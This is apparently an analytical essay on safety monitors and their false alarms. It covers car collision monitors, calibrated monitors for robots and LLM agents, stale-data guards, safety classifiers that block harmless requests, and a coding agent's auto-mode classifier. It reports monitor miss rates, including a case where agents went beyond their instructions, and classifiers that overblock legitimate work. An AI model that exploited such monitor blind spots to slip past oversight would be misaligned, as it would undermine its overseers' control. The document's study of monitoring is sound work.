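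This monitor is verifiable and, within its limits, sensitive, but it isn't very tolerant. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulation with an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in only one run out of ten. The paper's improved monitor also uses the controller's learned lane detection, and brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for those in the next one. With this version, the car finished seven runs out of ten. This supports Jackson and colleagues' view that a simple monitor needs help from the controller's perception to be tolerant.

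Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane information preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles, provided the lane detection is correct. They also assume that obstacles are stationary and sensors work. If the controller misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, as could happen in low sun, the monitor may treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane. As with certified control, the proof covers safety, while the evidence on needless stops comes from simulation.

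A monitor can also check for signs that learned perception is failing. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a rule for a neural network that detects pedestrians. The rule requires the network's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian is within 30 metres. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which is consistent with a false alarm in up to about 3% of such scenes.

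Some of the 29 correct alarms might also have led to needless braking. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the network's confidence dropped for three frames, although it never lost the pedestrian. The monitor correctly reported that the network had broken the rule, but the pedestrian may not have been in any danger.

In the two failures it missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A lidar certificate could have caught these errors if the pedestrian was in the car's path, because a person and a statue leave similar holes. The certificate ignores what an object is, so it causes needless stops for paper bags but also protects people whom the network has misclassified.

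### Cheaper proofs

In 2021, Jackson and colleagues called verification "prohibitively expensive". Their example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof was about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 32-line monitor would take about one person-month, and verifying the 2,162 lines of controller code would take about six person-years.

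AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

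These proofs cover only 239 entry points that developers use to test the libraries, and only inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the programs exit without crashing, mishandling memory or failing an internal check when run on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

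A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof about a complete program for x86, a processor type common in PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says the project combines leading AI models with expert guidance.

Verifying a monitor with a few thousand lines of ordinary code is therefore much more realistic than it was in 2021. Engineers could include the snow filter in the monitor and verify both, which weakens the case for moving the filter to the controller.

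AI-written proofs, like certified control, rely on checking being easier than finding. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the AI produces nonsense, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. A failed search can be more serious in certified control, because a car whose controller can't find a certificate may brake on a motorway, whereas an engineer whose AI can't find a proof just loses some time.

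Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the problem of perception, because engineers still have to state exactly what the software should do. They could prove that a snow filter removes every point with few neighbours, but this wouldn't show that those points are snow, since a thin branch may also produce such points. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, nobody has an exact definition of which images contain one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, specifying and modelling the system becomes the bottleneck. To prove that a monitor never stops for a paper bag, engineers would first have to define how a bag differs from a rock in the sensor's readings.

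## Learned monitors for robots and AI agents

Nobody has an exact rule for telling a paper bag from a rock in a sensor's readings, but a neural network can learn to do so from examples. Networks can also learn from examples to recognise harmful text, or a robot arm about to drop a cup.

Without an exact rule to check against, engineers can't prove that a learned monitor's decisions are correct. They can still record its scores on safe runs and use them to calculate how often a new safe run should trigger an alarm. This puts a limit on the false-alarm rate but doesn't prove that false alarms never happen.

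### Setting a threshold from 999 safe runs

Suppose a monitor scores a robot's safety at every step, with low scores meaning danger. Engineers collect 999 runs that they know were safe and note the lowest score in each. They set the threshold at the tenth lowest of these 999 scores. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever a score falls below that threshold.

Now the robot makes another safe run, which brings the total to 1,000. If the new run is like the old ones, its lowest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It triggers an alarm only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only make an alarm less likely.

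With n safe runs and a limit of ε on the false-alarm rate, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is the largest whole number with k/(n + 1) ≤ ε. A 1% limit needs at least 99 safe runs, because with fewer, even the lowest score is too high a threshold.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million safe runs produce about 10,000 false alarms. That rate may be fine for a robot that makes 50 runs a day, but a company whose AI agents make a million runs a day would need a much lower one.

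The calculation assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 runs is equally likely. A new task, a software update or a dirty camera can violate it.

The limit on false alarms holds however bad the monitor's score is. A monitor that produced random numbers would still raise false alarms in 1% of safe runs, but it would catch only about 1% of the hazards. Engineers can calibrate on hazardous runs instead, which limits the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes this approach for automated cars, fixing the acceptable rate of missed collisions and then trying to minimize false alarms.

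### How far to trust the 1%

The threshold is based on each run's lowest score because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent steps and 64% over twenty. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this problem, even when the errors at successive steps are related.

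The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and it may contain unusually many or few low scores. For nearly half of these sets, the rate is above 1%, although it rarely exceeds 1.6%.

A stricter method gives 95% confidence that the false alarm rate for this particular set is within the limit. With 999 runs and a 1% limit, it puts the threshold at the fifth lowest score instead of the tenth, so the monitor misses more hazards. The method needs at least 59 safe runs for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit, according to Gao's formula. These runs must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent runs.

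### Tests on language models

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both methods on text as a language model generated it. They define false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any point, given that the complete output is safe.

| Material | What counted as unsafe | Source of the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths solutions by two language models | A wrong final answer | A model trained to check each step |
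| Conversations between human testers and a language model | A conversation in which the testers obtained harmful output | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| Single exchanges from a dataset called FineHarm | A harmful response | A small model trained on the same dataset |

The simple threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the chosen limits in all three settings. One version of a more complex rival method exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by the weaker maths model, which got 26% of problems right. The simple threshold also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution, though the rival methods sometimes caught more errors overall.

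The share of unsafe outputs the monitors caught depended on the score. They caught almost all of them in FineHarm, where the classifier had trained on similar material, but fewer than 80% in the testers' conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the maths checker with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the swap reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to around half.

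These tests favour calibration because the old and new outputs came from the same datasets. The last comparison used limits from 5% to 50%, so it is also weak evidence of how many hazards a monitor would catch at the much lower rates that a busy service needs.

### When new runs differ from old ones

Robots often have to attempt tasks for which no recorded runs exist, so it is standard practice to calibrate their failure monitors on known tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that calibrates its threshold on successful runs of known tasks and then uses it on new ones. According to the paper, the limit on false alarms holds only approximately on the new tasks.

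A monitor's false-alarm rate on new tasks can be well above its calibrated limit. Gao tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Calibration gave 95% confidence that one monitor would raise false alarms in at most 10% of safe cases, where each case was a set of attempts at the same task. On new tasks, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had been like those used for calibration, a result this bad would have occurred by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

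Another monitor in this test caught none of the 38 cases that contained unsafe behaviour when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm limit. Yet when an unsafe run was paired with a safe one, it gave the unsafe run the higher danger score 92% of the time. A monitor can rank most runs correctly and still give its highest danger scores to safe ones, and only the highest scores trigger alarms when the false-alarm limit is low.

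In a second test, on tasks in a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe examples for calibration. A 10% limit needs 29, so the method set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

Limits on false alarms still depend on runs being similar, even when a computer has checked the proof. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check its limits on false alarms. Its monitor learns readable rules for when to stop a coding agent that is likely to fail, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool reports an error", and then accumulates evidence as if it were betting.

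In a simple version, the evidence starts at 1. Suppose that in a run that will succeed, each step has at most a 20% chance of meeting the rule, whatever happened before it. The monitor multiplies the evidence by 2.5 at each step that meets the rule and by 0.625 at every other step. The average multiplier in a successful run is then at most 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that stops the agent at 20 therefore stops at most 5% of successful runs. The earliest it can stop a run is after four steps, if all four meet the rule.

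Chen and colleagues prove limits for rules learned from recorded runs. They assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones and that swapping one recorded run for another would barely change the rules. In their experiment, the monitor stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded and reduced the text the agent processed by about a third. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 32, three of which would have succeeded. If the test was that small, the false-alarm rate is based on only 22 runs that would have succeeded.

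### Alarms on safe runs

Monitors for AI agents can have low precision even on benchmarks, where unsafe behaviour is common. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, collected 510 alarms from common monitors and found that 239 were on safe runs. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9%. They later collected a larger set from a third benchmark, which makes up the last two rows of the table.

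| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | Alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 56 | 30 (53.6%) |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian (2B) | 76 | 44 (57.9%) |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 269 | 122 (45.4%) |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard (4B) | 109 | 43 (39.4%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG (4B) | 2,427 | 213 (8.8%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian (2B) | 1,627 | 425 (26.1%) |

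An alarm counted as false if the benchmark labelled the agent's run as safe, so any mistakes in those labels also affect the false-alarm counts.

Like any measure of precision, these percentages depend on the mix of safe and unsafe runs. AgentDoG's alarms are false 45% of the time on one benchmark and 9% on another. Ordinary use probably contains a far smaller share of unsafe runs than any of these benchmarks. If the ratio of unsafe to safe runs were a tenth as large and the monitors' error rates stayed the same, about 90% of the alarms in the first set would be false.

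Yan and colleagues propose a way to order these alarms for review, with the likely false ones first. The monitor's own scores are little help. The 27 alarms that it scored as least dangerous include 12 false ones, and 27 chosen at random would include about 13.

The audit learns from 40 runs that people have verified as safe and from many unlabelled alarms. This is difficult because the monitor accepted the verified runs, while false alarms are safe runs that it rejected, so the two groups may look quite different. A program that treated every alarm as unsafe would learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

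To avoid this, the method adjusts the verified runs to look more like runs that trigger alarms. During training, it also gives less weight to ranking an alarm as unsafe if the run looks plausibly safe. Three separately trained models then rank the alarms, and a final model learns from the middle of the three positions each alarm receives. A last step adjusts the order by comparing related alarms with one another and with the verified runs.

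With this order, the first 27 alarms included about 23 false ones on average, compared with 17 for the best alternative method. On the larger set, reviewing the first 5% of alarms revealed 94 false ones, compared with 66 for the same alternative and 34 for the monitor's own scores. More than half of the alarms in that first 5% were true, so dismissing them automatically would be dangerous, and Yan and colleagues leave the decision to human reviewers. The audit can save reviewers time, but an agent that the monitor has stopped can't resume until someone reviews its alarm.

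### Guards that block outdated information

Some false alarms from agent monitors are unrelated to learning. An agent may read a database record, spend a minute planning, and then act on information that has since changed. Developers can guard against this by blocking the action if the record's version number has gone up. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that this check also blocks actions when the change is harmless.

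In the paper's example, an agent plans to put a new copy of some data into use after reading that it passed validation. If someone then adds an audit note to the record, the action is still safe. If a new validation fails, the action is unsafe. Both changes raise the version number by one.

Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of guard on 16 such operations in a real database, testing each guard on 1,600 harmless changes. They also tested five hazards that the operations' written safety conditions didn't cover.

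| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions allowed, written conditions | Extra hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | None | 2 of 5 |
| Whether this record has changed | 80% | None | 2 of 5 |
| Whether the safety conditions still hold | 0% | None | 5 of 5 |

The figure is 80% because four-fifths of the harmless changes in the test altered the record. The guard would block fewer actions in a system where most changes do not alter the record.

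Checking the safety conditions directly prevents these needless blocks, as in Ray's account of rules that a gate can enforce exactly. But the list of conditions has to be complete. In one of the extra hazards, an approval expired after the agent had read it. The guard that checked conditions let the action through because nobody had listed expiry as a condition, while the cruder guards blocked it because the record had changed. A crude guard can therefore offer some protection against hazards that its designers forgot, though it also causes many needless blocks.

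False alarms do the most harm in a busy system. In a test where 16 other programs kept changing records and 70% of their changes were harmless, agents safely completed 78% of attempts with the guard that checked conditions, 34% with the guard that checked the record's version, and 4% with the guard that reacted to any change.

### When acting on an alarm isn't worthwhile

A monitor may predict failures well and still make a robot less efficient. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this on two robot controllers using RESCUE, their method of restarting a simulated robot from a saved moment. They recorded 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, and made 128,340 restarts.

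From a saved moment, the robot either carried on or followed a short recovery script, in which it paused, sometimes let go of what it was holding, and backed away. The researchers also used the run logs to calculate the loss from a third response, stopping, resetting everything and trying again.

The main tests used the two controllers at full strength on tasks with added disturbances. For one controller, a monitor that tracked how long the arm had gone without moving much caught 88% of failures but also stopped 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Resetting in response to its alarms gave a worse overall result than never intervening.

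A true alarm saved very little. In every failure in the study, the robot ran out of time at step 220 and needed a reset anyway. The average true alarm came at step 133, so it saved only 87 steps of waiting. The researchers measured savings in resets and assumed that the time for a typical successful run was worth a tenth of a reset. A true alarm therefore saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets.

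A false alarm added about 1.24 resets, because it triggered an unnecessary reset and made the robot start the task again. It took about 14 true alarms to save that many resets. In every 100 runs, the monitor raised about 12 true alarms, which saved 1.1 resets in total, and six false alarms, which added nearly eight.

The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor would break even is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/k,

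where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures it catches, s the saving from a true alarm and k the cost of a false one. Here that is 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09/1.24, or about 1%. Even a perfect detector that identified every failure at the first step could afford a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

Researchers usually judge such monitors by how well and how early their scores separate failed runs from successful ones. The monitors in the study passed 61 of 75 comparisons on measures of this kind, but none of the 15 comparisons based on cost showed an improvement over never intervening.

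The monitors' scores on the usual measures partly reflected how close each run was to its time limit. Every failed run lasted 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could tell failures and successes apart perfectly. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each run, the first monitor's score for separating failures from successes fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

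Calibration also did not transfer to the final test, where a learned monitor with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms stopped 26.5% of successful runs. Another monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but its estimated cost was still slightly higher than that of never intervening.

Responding to alarms more gently, by following the recovery script instead of resetting, cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but not enough to show a benefit in the main tests. In five of eight cases, the threshold that minimised cost on the validation runs produced no alarms on the test runs.

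When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened one controller so that it failed more often, a learned monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations. They don't rule out that intervening can be worthwhile, and they make no claim about better recovery methods. They also note that they assumed the costs and ran all the tests in simulation.

The lack of damage from failures matters most for safety. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a true alarm always came in time to prevent that damage. The saving from a true alarm would rise from 0.09 to 1.09 resets, and the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. The same monitor, with its 7.25% false-alarm rate, would then be worth using.

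### Harmless requests blocked by classifiers

Companies that offer AI models use learned monitors called classifiers to check requests and responses for dangerous content. Anthropic reported that an early version of its classifiers raised its model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

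A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But if nearly all requests are harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, or 500 per million requests.

Such a low average can hide a high rate for some users. If one request in 100 concerned biology and the classifier wrongly blocked only biology requests, a 0.05% average would mean it wrongly blocked up to 5% of them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found this kind of pattern in classifiers that read a model's activations. A low false alarm rate on one benchmark didn't hold for harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The main classifiers blocked most of these harmless requests at their original thresholds, and still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 after recalibration.

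Anthropic deliberately accepted a high false-alarm rate when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic writes that it blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This applies the cost rule for thresholds with a very large C_miss. A less capable model answered the blocked queries, so a needless block did less harm to users than an outright refusal would have.

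At launch, Claude Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In a small outside test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, or 36%. The two figures are compatible because most sessions don't involve such questions.

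In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology blocks in its tests. By September, some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These figures count all interventions, so they don't show how many of the remaining ones are false alarms or whether the classifiers now miss more harmful requests. Anthropic's help page for later versions, including Fable 5.2, says the company is still working to reduce false positives.

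Needless blocks can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

New threats can raise the false-alarm rate again. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adjusted its classifiers to respond to such threats.

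### Blocking a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic says most actions never reach the classifier because fixed rules allow harmless ones, such as reading or searching files.

The classifier works in two stages. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the full system 0.4%, according to Anthropic's figures reported by gu-log (2026). The second stage reduced false alarms partly by allowing more actions, which also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

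At a rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that took 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one needless block if the errors were independent.

An outside test found many more errors of both kinds. It used 128 scenarios built from four maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The system blocked 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%) and allowed 115 of 142 unsafe ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Another AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Ordinary work probably contains fewer borderline cases, so 0.4% may be closer to what a typical user experiences, but the outside test better shows how the classifier handles vague instructions.

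A needless block usually does little harm here. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.
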